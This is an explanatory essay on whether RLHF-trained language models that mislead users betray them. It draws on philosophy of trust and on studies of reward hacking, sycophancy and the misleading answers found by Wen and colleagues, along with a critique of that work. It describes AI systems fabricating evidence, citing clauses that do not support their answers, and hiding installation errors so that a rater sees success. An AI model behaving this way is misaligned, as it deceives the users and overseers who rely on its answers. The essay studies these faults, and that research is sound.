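# When human feedback teaches a language model to mislead: is it betrayal?

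## What would it mean to say that a trained model betrayed someone?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text and then usually train it again on people's judgements of its answers. This second stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, but it has a known weakness: people can only reward what looks right to them. If a convincing wrong answer looks better than a candid one, the training favours it, even though nobody at the company wanted that. Whether a model with such a habit can betray the people it misleads depends partly on facts about training and partly on what betrayal is, which philosophers disagree about.

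Suppose a tenant wants to move out four months before her lease ends. She pastes the lease into an AI assistant and asks whether she can end it early. The assistant says she can, with one month's notice, and cites clause 14. But clause 14 is about subletting, and nothing in the lease allows early termination. She gives notice, moves out, and then learns that she owes the landlord the remaining rent.

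The assistant answers this way because of its training. Its developer paid raters, people who judge a model's outputs, and gave them three minutes per answer, which is too little time to read a lease. The raters preferred confident replies with citations to replies that hedged or admitted a doubt. Training on their preferences gave the model a trained disposition, a stable tendency to answer confidently and to cite something, although nobody told it to cite clauses that do not support its answers.

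That disposition misled three parties. The rater, checking later versions of the assistant, saw a clause number, had no time to look the clause up and marked the answer as good. The developer saw the scores rise from one version to the next and concluded that the assistant had become better at reading leases, when it had become better at satisfying raters. The tenant, who needed the answer for her own use, acted on it and lost money. She had no part in producing the disposition, but the rater contributed through her preferences, and the developer set the time limit and released the product. The developer therefore helped produce the disposition that misled it, and could be accused of betrayal along with the model.

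The time limit in the tenant's case is based on a real experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). They put the limit on the people who tested the trained model, whereas the tenant's case puts it on the people whose preferences trained the model. They also point out that developers who spot-check a few answers are human too and can miss the same errors as the raters. Other researchers dispute the experiment's main result, but the tenant's case does not assume it.

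### How RLHF works

Developers begin by collecting comparisons, in which a rater sees a question and two answers and marks the better one. The record usually includes the choice but little about the reason for it. If a rater picked an answer because it cited clause 14, the record does not show whether she looked at that clause.

Asking a person to judge every answer that a model produces in training would be far too slow and expensive, so developers next fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

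1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose raters chose the answer with a citation in 73 of every 100 pairs that were otherwise alike. A citation will then add about one point to an answer's score, whether or not the cited clause supports the answer, unless the raters' choices distinguished citations that support the answer from those that don't.

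The last step is to optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Wen and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each change small. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without one the language model can end up producing gibberish that scores well.

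The model chooses nothing in this procedure. The algorithm calculates a direction in which to shift each parameter and shifts it. The model never considers becoming more confident and agrees to it. A trainee in a letting agency who noticed that customers like firm answers could reflect on that and decide to keep saying "I'm not sure" when she wasn't sure. The parameter change involves no such reflection. Many current assistants do generate reasoning before they answer, but even if something in that reasoning amounts to a choice, the model would be making it with the disposition already in place.

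There is some evidence that people reward citations of the tenant's kind. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, built a public website where users put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better reply. In seven weeks they gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. They then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285.

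This result makes the tenant's case plausible but doesn't show that it happens. It is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason. The voters were also users judging replies to their own questions, not paid raters working under a time limit. Still, users' votes and raters' judgements are less distinct than they sound, because Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, the general model-comparison site where Search Arena ran as a tab.

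### Reliance, trust and betrayal

The modern philosophical discussion of trust starts largely from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the moral philosopher Annette Baier asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. She answered that to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards you. People can also rely on each other's habits, fear or greed. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will still buy there, and may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, long after they have stopped trusting anyone. A customer might instead rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and, separately, trust him to want his customers unharmed.

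Baier's best-known example concerns the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, Baier says, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. In Pettit's (2004) version, the washerwomen of Königsberg relied on Kant to pass on his afternoon walk at the same time each day. They could plan their work around him, but they did not trust him to take the walk, because he was not taking it for their sake and nothing in their dealings with him called for it.

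The tenant may be in the position of Kant's neighbours if she uses the assistant simply because it has usually been right. But another of Baier's examples fits her at least as well. People in a foreign city ask strangers for directions, and they trust the strangers to direct them properly or admit that they do not know the way. The tenant got no such admission. It matters little if she never thought about whether she trusted the assistant, since Baier allows for trust of which the truster is unaware. But a stranger can have good will, and if a model has none, then on Baier's account there was nothing in it for the tenant to trust.

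In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod sets out two of the main objections to Baier's account of the difference between trust and reliance. People seem able to trust strangers without presuming any good will, perhaps by counting on common decency. And a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, so relying on good will cannot be enough for trust. Most philosophers still accept that trust is more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it requires. McLeod adds that the truster depends on the other's competence and willingness. An assistant that cannot follow a lease lacks competence. If an assistant could have reported its doubt, but its training had made doing so unrewarding, its failure looks more like unwillingness. That resemblance is a large part of why people might describe the tenant's case in moral terms.

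Richard Holton argued in 1994 that trust differs from reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. To trust someone to do something is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they succeed. He compares a climber who takes a rope with one who takes a partner's hand. The two may be equally reliable, but only taking the hand involves trust. The tenant could easily meet Holton's test, since she was doing more than relying if she was ready to feel betrayed by a false answer. It does not follow that anything betrayed her, because a person can be ready to feel betrayed by something incapable of betrayal, just as a child can be angry with a chair.

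Holton's formula also combines betraying trust with letting it down, which Baier had distinguished. Baier wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", which names three conditions. The philosopher Rowland Stout complains in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022) that most later writers noticed only two of them and came to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.

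Disappointment is milder than being let down or betrayed. It requires only that something a person counted on did not happen, even if no one is at fault. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but saying that it betrayed her would be a joke. Being let down requires a breach of trust, meaning that someone failed to do what another person trusted them to do. Stout's examples include a goalkeeper whose defender leaves the near post uncovered and a climber whose partner drops the rope. Both are real failures towards another person, but Stout thinks "betrayed" is the wrong word for them, even though the climber may die, so the size of the harm does not settle whether someone was betrayed.

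Betrayal is a different and more serious kind of wrong than letting someone down. Stout gives the example of a journal editor who is waiting for a promised article. An author who misses the deadline has let the editor down, and the editor could reasonably resent it. An author who finishes the article but sends it to a rival journal has done something the editor may well call betrayal. Stout's explanation is that the second author owed the editor loyalty and did not show it. Other accounts explain the difference in other ways, but the contrast is hard to deny.

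Stout gives an example very close to the tenant's case. Someone asks a stranger the time, and the stranger gets it wrong. Stout says the trust was misplaced but not betrayed. He adds that trust in experts is often like this too, with no prospect of betrayal, and the tenant was using the assistant much as she would have used an expert on leases. But the stranger presumably made an honest mistake, whereas the assistant's answer came from a disposition that training had strengthened because such answers win approval. A stranger who confidently named a time whenever he was asked, because people liked him for it, would be less innocent, though that might not make him a traitor.

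### What the case turns on

Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made their models better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, trace much of that result to faults in the set-up, such as a reward model that was not given the story the answers were about. When they fixed the faults in one of the experiments, training made the model more accurate, but they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so the disagreement is about how often ordinary training makes misleading people a habit.

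The tenant ended up with a false belief, but whether the model deceived them depends on the definition of deception. Some definitions require an intention to produce the false belief, while others require only that misleading people brought some benefit. Wen and colleagues called the behaviour U-Sophistry to indicate that the developers did not intend it, and the name leaves open what, if anything, was happening in the model. A speaker may also be indifferent to the truth, which is a different fault from lying.

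The tenant may not have had a relationship with the assistant that it could betray. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He thinks talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who develop and use it. If he is right, the tenant relied on the assistant roughly as she relies on her alarm clock, and anyone looking for a betrayer should look at the company.

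Betrayal may also require a choice. The author who sent his article to a rival journal chose to do so, but the assistant did not choose to become something that cites clauses for effect. Volitionism holds that people are answerable only for what traces back to their own choice or control, which would exclude a disposition installed by training. Attributionism holds that people can be answerable for attitudes they never chose, so long as those attitudes express their values. Applying it to a model would require deciding whether the model has values of its own. The developer did make choices, including the three-minute limit, so the answer may differ for the company and the model.

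## How can training on human ratings teach a model to mislead when nobody wants it to?

The developer in the tenant's case wanted correct readings of leases, but it collected the approval of people who had three minutes to check them. Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward that are easy to confuse here. The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, in this case a correct answer about the lease. The human reward is the judgement of the people who check answers, usually under time pressure. The proxy reward is the score used in training, which in most RLHF comes from a reward model.

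Despite its name, the oracle reward is also a human judgement. Developers usually establish it by combining the verdicts of several experts who have no time limit, which costs too much to do on a large scale. A housing lawyer with enough time would have seen that clause 14 is about subletting.

### Where the rewards come apart

The human reward differs from the oracle reward when people take shortcuts in judging answers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with their views.

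Hiring more raters does not help if they all work under the same time limit. Averaging their ratings may cancel out individual carelessness, but it doesn't remove the effect of a pressure that moves everyone's choices in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that if distressing work shifts what raters reward, the shift could persist in the reward model even though random noise would mostly average out. They present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it, but the statistical point applies equally to a three-minute limit.

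The proxy reward also departs from the human reward because people judge only a tiny part of what the model does in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, was an early demonstration of the method in video games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, and the reward model scored nearly all of that with nobody watching. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the results could be bizarre. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

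Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving what the developer meant the score to measure. The Pong player is one example, though it fooled nobody. Wen and colleagues mention another, a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure of quality even though its summaries were barely readable and anyone who looked at them would reject them.

A model that misleads people has to exploit a fault that the reward model shares with them. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that U-Sophistry arises because RLHF tends to create such shared faults. If raters are swayed by rhetoric, the reward model will score it highly, and training will encourage rhetoric that also works on people. Wen and colleagues add that misleading people is harder than ordinary reward hacking. The language model is trained on the reward model's scores, without direct contact with the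 evaluators, and a trick that raises the scores may not work on people.

### How optimisation enlarges a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how optimisation affects a fault of this kind. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The tenant's case would be an example if she had written that she was fairly sure one month's notice was enough. But their central result covers any behaviour that one can mark as present or absent in an answer, including citing irrelevant clauses.

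They start from the usual goal of the last training stage, which is to maximise

(average reward) − (1/β) × (distance from the base model).

The base model is the language model as it stood before this stage. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β expresses how hard training pushes towards reward. When it is small, the penalty for moving dominates and the model hardly changes. For any given question, the ideal solution is

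new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z,

where *r* is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore invents no answers. It multiplies the probability of each existing answer by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescales.

It follows that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the weight e^(βr), which means that answers showing the behaviour carry more weight on average than answers without it. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other. The change in the behaviour's frequency is then

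Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance settles whether the behaviour spreads or recedes.

Suppose raters who compare a confident wrong answer with a candid one choose the wrong one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of one point. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every misleading answer gets a reward of 1, every candid answer gets 0, and 30 of every 100 answers from the base model are misleading. At β = 1, each misleading answer has a weight of *e*, about 2.72, and each candid answer a weight of 1. The 30 misleading answers then have a total weight of about 81.5 and the 70 candid ones a total of 70, so the misleading share rises from 30% to 81.5 out of 151.5, or about 54%. At β = 2 it is about 76%, and at β = 3 about 90%.

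The table compares this case with two variations, one in which raters favour candour to the same degree and one in which the base model rarely misleads.

| β | 30% misleading at the start; raters choose the misleading answer 73% of the time | 30% misleading at the start; raters choose the candid answer 73% of the time | 1% misleading at the start; raters choose the misleading answer 73% of the time |
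|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 17% |

If raters favour candour, the same procedure almost eliminates the misleading answers, so optimisation alone does not cause them. The base model also matters a great deal. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when the base model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. The problem is probably worse with difficult leases than with simple ones, because a model that often misreads a document produces more wrong answers for training to select from.

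The calculation uses only the starting share, the reward gap and β, with no term for what the developer or the model intends.

### What has to be true of the raters

Shapira and colleagues also ask what kind of rater bias produces a reward gap. They pair each answer that agrees with the user's false belief with each answer that corrects it. For each pair, they take the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of choosing the correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward gap for the pair. If the average over all pairs is positive, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction, and gentle optimisation will make agreement more common. They prove this for a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly. The conclusion also holds for an imperfect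 fit if the bias is large enough compared with the error. They state the condition for agreement and correction, but the proof uses only the division of answers into two classes, so it also applies to misleading and candid answers.

Shapira and colleagues show that training doesn't necessarily make misleading answers more common, even when raters choose them over candid ones most of the time. Suppose nine in ten misleading answers are polished and have a reward of 1, as before, while the tenth cites a clause from somebody else's lease. Raters almost never choose that one, and its reward is −10. Misleading answers still win about 66% of comparisons with candid ones, but their average reward is −0.1, slightly below the candid answers' reward of 0, so very gentle training would make them a little rarer.

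But the average reward is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Strong optimisation favours whichever kind of answer has the highest-reward examples, even if they are rare. At β = 1, the misleading share in this example rises from 30% to about 51%. Training has removed nearly all the crude errors and multiplied the polished ones, so the remaining errors are also harder to catch. Strong optimisation can also reduce the misleading share. If one candid answer in ten were so well put that it had a reward of 3, while the other candid answers stayed at 0 and every misleading answer had a reward of 1, the misleading share would rise slightly to 34% at β = 0.5 and then fall to about 7% at β = 2.

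Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as happens on public voting sites. For example, a tenant who hopes to move out would find it hard to mark down an answer that says she can.

They then checked how often public reward models have the tilt that their theory requires. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, but on roughly 30 to 40% they scored agreement higher on average, so the training signal favoured an error. The researchers then drew several answers from another model and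 kept the one with the highest score, a simple way to optimise without retraining. As they had predicted, agreement became more frequent on the questions where the tilt favoured it and less frequent on the others.

The measured tilt may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style rather than for agreement, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They obtained the two sets of responses by giving the language model different instructions, one of which told it to support the user. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use larger ones that outsiders cannot examine.

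### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can lack information as well as time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. People judged it from video, and it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

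Some of the robot's movements happened to look like grasping from where the camera stood. People preferred clips of those movements, so training made the movements more frequent. The robot did not need any notion of a camera or an audience. More time with the same clips might not have helped the evaluators much, because a flat picture did not show the distance between the hand and the object.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of such cases. They assume that a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and then judges how good the whole probably was. RLHF that ignores this limitation will select the behaviour that looks best to the rater, given that belief. Looking best and being best can then diverge in two ways, which the researchers define by comparison with the behaviour that really is best:

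- *Deceptive inflation* occurs when the rater overestimates the work by more, on average, than under the best behaviour, and the work also looks better to the rater than the best behaviour would.
- *Overjustification* occurs when the rater underestimates the work by less, on average, than under the best behaviour, but the work itself is worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar fault because it involves giving people accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets her supervisor for an hour a week. She could report on the past week in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on her report, the supervisor will know exactly how hard she worked but will have no time to give her advice.

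Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. In these cases, if RLHF selects a behaviour that is not truly the best, and would not have selected the best one, the selected behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Neither definition refers to what the model intends.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands into a terminal. It has to install a graphics driver and then a second program that depends on the driver. The rater sees only the log, where a successful installation leaves a confirmation and a failed one leaves an error message. But the assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. It can also stop after installing the driver. If the log confirms the driver and shows nothing more, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install the second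 program or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful second installation is worth 10 points, stopping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −10. A rater who sees nothing in the log after the driver, and who thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, will rate that log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error message. A success leaves the same confirmation whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so suppressing them doesn't change the rating when the installation works and raises it when the installation fails. RLHF will select suppression as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. Lang and colleagues derived such thresholds mathematically and then trained small simulated agents, whose behaviour in this example changed where the theory predicted.

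Making the rater more suspicious only partly solves the problem. If the second installation is unlikely to succeed, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious rater will see the lack of further log output as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF can then select an assistant that attempts the installation anyway, just to produce log output, which is called overjustification.

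The rater in the tenant's case is in much the same position as someone reading the log. The rater can't tell whether an answer without caveats came from an assistant that had no reason for doubt or from one that left its doubts out. If raters usually assume there was no reason for doubt, training will reward leaving doubts out. If they become suspicious, training may favour an assistant that quotes a dozen clauses to prove it has read the lease and buries the answer among them.

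Raters who knew exactly how the model tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would not have this problem. They would misjudge individual runs, but their mistakes would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A more practical idea is to give the learning algorithm a description of what raters can and cannot see. They tried this in four small simulations and got the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those results to luck. But ratings contain no information about a difference that no rater can observe. A log that ends in success looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the ratings alone cannot establish how much anyone minds the hiding.

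### Why the theory cannot give the size of the effect

Both accounts describe idealised training. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution, whereas real reward models learn from limited data and real training only approximates that solution. Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate expected values from a belief about everything that might have happened, which they admit is unrealistic. Their simulations used artificial raters and tasks of a few steps, with no language model. Ratings of real answers also reward several things at once, including accuracy where raters can check the facts, so training might make an assistant right more often and also harder to catch when it is wrong.

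The theory establishes an incentive and its direction, but not the size of its effect. If raters chose the misleading answer 55% of the time instead of 73%, training at β = 1 would raise the misleading share only from 30% to about 34%, a change that a test on a few hundred answers could easily miss. If they chose it 73% of the time and β were 3, the share would reach 90%. Only measurements on a real system could show which result is closer to the tenant's assistant.

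## Does it happen in practice?

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people with about 150 hours of human evaluation. They showed people a language model's answers from before and after RLHF, asked whether each was correct, and compared their judgments with the known solutions. Approval and correctness should rise together if RLHF only made the model better at its task, but if it made the model more misleading, approval should rise more than correctness and people should accept more of the wrong answers.

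### What Wen and colleagues did

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the right one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which option was right. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

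Both language models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. The reading model was a version of Llama 2, and the programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good answers, and the "before" results come from that stage.

The reading task had two RLHF runs, each with a different reward model. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The task-specific reward model was trained on data from an earlier study in which people judged answers together with the arguments for them, without a time limit.

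The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between people's verdicts and true correctness (0.49). The score imitated a hurried rater reasonably well, but no human ratings were used in this part of the training.

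Thirty-five people from Upwork, a freelancing site, evaluated answers in the reading task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with all of the model's answers. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They saw each question only once and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

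| Set-up | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators gave a mistaken verdict more than half of the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance, even though they had the passage and were paid for correct verdicts.

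Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a loss of effort could explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% of the programmers. The readers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds, up from 540). With only ten programmers, however, the rise in their error rate barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

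### How the answers misled people

The reading model made up evidence even before RLHF, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical. RLHF made the invented evidence more convincing. Asked about the likely effect of moving funds to open-access journals, the model chose the wrong option both before and after RLHF. At first it argued in general terms about subscriptions and publication fees. After RLHF it gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for the gains to the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. In other cases the model cited a real sentence from the passage that did not support its answer, as the tenant's assistant did with clause 14.

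The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, it usually kept to one side, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. Wen and colleagues give examples of these changes but do not count how often each occurred. Still, the examples fit the theory that RLHF selects among behaviors a model already shows.

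In programming, many wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. For one problem, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. Evaluators could easily find the fault in the earlier program because it had a clear structure, but the later program passed all of their tests. On average, programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that experienced programmers look for first. The researchers could not find the errors by examining the model's internal activity either, although the same method had worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

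Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The reading model earned reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. They tested these models on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because nothing in its training rewarded a good argument, and many evaluators said they were unsure. These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning causes the problem regardless of what is rewarded. They also suggest that the researchers' training code could improve a model.

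### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment, using AI feedback in place of human feedback. They began with the reading task and the general reward model, and at first they got the same training result, with the reward model's score going up and accuracy going down a little. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original researchers had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. This made Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suspicious enough to go through the code.

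The reward model received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the story. It could therefore assess whether the argument sounded plausible, but could not check it. The same was true of the task-specific reward model, both when it was trained on people's judgements and when it scored answers.

The language model also received too little of the story. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o, a larger model, compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. Without the relevant text, a model can usually only guess. If its judge can't check the guess, the best way to raise the score is to make the guess sound good.

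The critics say that the original paper mentions neither of these facts. This is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so a reader could not have worked out from the table what each model saw.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the set-up and reran the experiment. They gave both models the full story and had the language model reason before it answered. Llama 2 can't take in more than 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

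Because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had changed several things at once, they ran an ablation, a test that reverses one change to see what difference it made. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but once again left the story out of the reward model's input and shortened the language model's copy of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return. They take this as evidence that the original result was fragile, because either a newer model or a modest change of prompts was enough to make the reward hacking disappear.

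The ablation also counts against the critics' claim that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, because removing the text again did not bring the hacking back. That result depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires the score to rise and accuracy to fall. The usual definition could also include a run in which the score rises and accuracy hardly changes. The critics did not collect people's judgments of the answers, which would be needed to tell whether the model had become more persuasive.

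The run on true correctness is another problem for the critique, because accuracy improved in that run. If the researchers shortened the stories there too, the model must have found a way to do better without the missing text, perhaps from the wording of the options. The shortened stories would then have made accuracy hard to learn, but not impossible.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll acknowledge that they reran only one of the three set-ups, because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days and they had a small academic budget. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, so the absence of reward hacking makes an effect on people less likely. That is reasonable, but a model can become more accurate and still make its remaining errors more convincing.

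By a rough calculation, the rise in accuracy would still leave users as a group better off. Suppose people accept 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards, as they did with the general reward model. In the original experiment, about 48 of every 100 answers were wrong before RLHF and about 50 afterwards, so people would accept about 22 wrong answers before and 35 after. In the repaired set-up, only 28 of every 100 were wrong after RLHF. If people still accepted 70.2% of those, they would accept about 20 wrong answers, fewer than before training. But a user who received a wrong answer, as the tenant did, would still be less likely to notice the error than before RLHF.

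The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But the critics did not rerun this task, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. A simpler explanation also supports the original claim. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that do so. The result's weakness is that it depends on ten evaluators and on a score that only imitates human judgement.

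### The reply

One version of the critics' article includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the reward models were flawed by design because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They describe the work as a model organism, meaning a system built to show a fault so that scientists can study it. They point out that they never told the model to deceive anyone, never trained it on examples of deception and never rewarded deception as such. For that reason, they regard the effect on people as unintended, even if they knew the reward was imperfect.

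They also defend the set-up as realistic. They say that popular training software commonly shortens long texts, and that the leading companies can probably afford to train on long documents but many others cannot. They withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They write that "Intentionality is a spectrum" and concede that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

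The point about raters has some force, since a reward model that never sees the document resembles the hurried raters in the tenant's case, though it is an extreme version of them. Before RLHF, evaluators who had the passage for three minutes rejected more than half of the wrong answers, so a hurried reader is better placed than a judge with no text. The critics add that the judges in the earlier study, on which the researchers modelled this choice, had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Nor does the raters' lack of time justify hiding most of the story from the language model, since the tenant's assistant had the whole lease and could have answered correctly.

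The reply also changes what the experiment is evidence for. In the paper, Wen and colleagues described their pipeline as standard and their practices as innocuous, which suggested that ordinary RLHF would have a similar effect. A model organism can show that an effect is possible under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are. On either side's account, the reading results are best understood as showing what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to get the answer right.

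### Training on users' own feedback

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll distinguish between feedback from paid raters and feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a chat window. They accept that training on user feedback has already led released products to mislead people. The best-known case is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their doubts are about ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

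Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier helped to lead an experiment on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why users may be easier to exploit than paid raters. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general. Users tell it about themselves, so it can learn to treat some of them differently.

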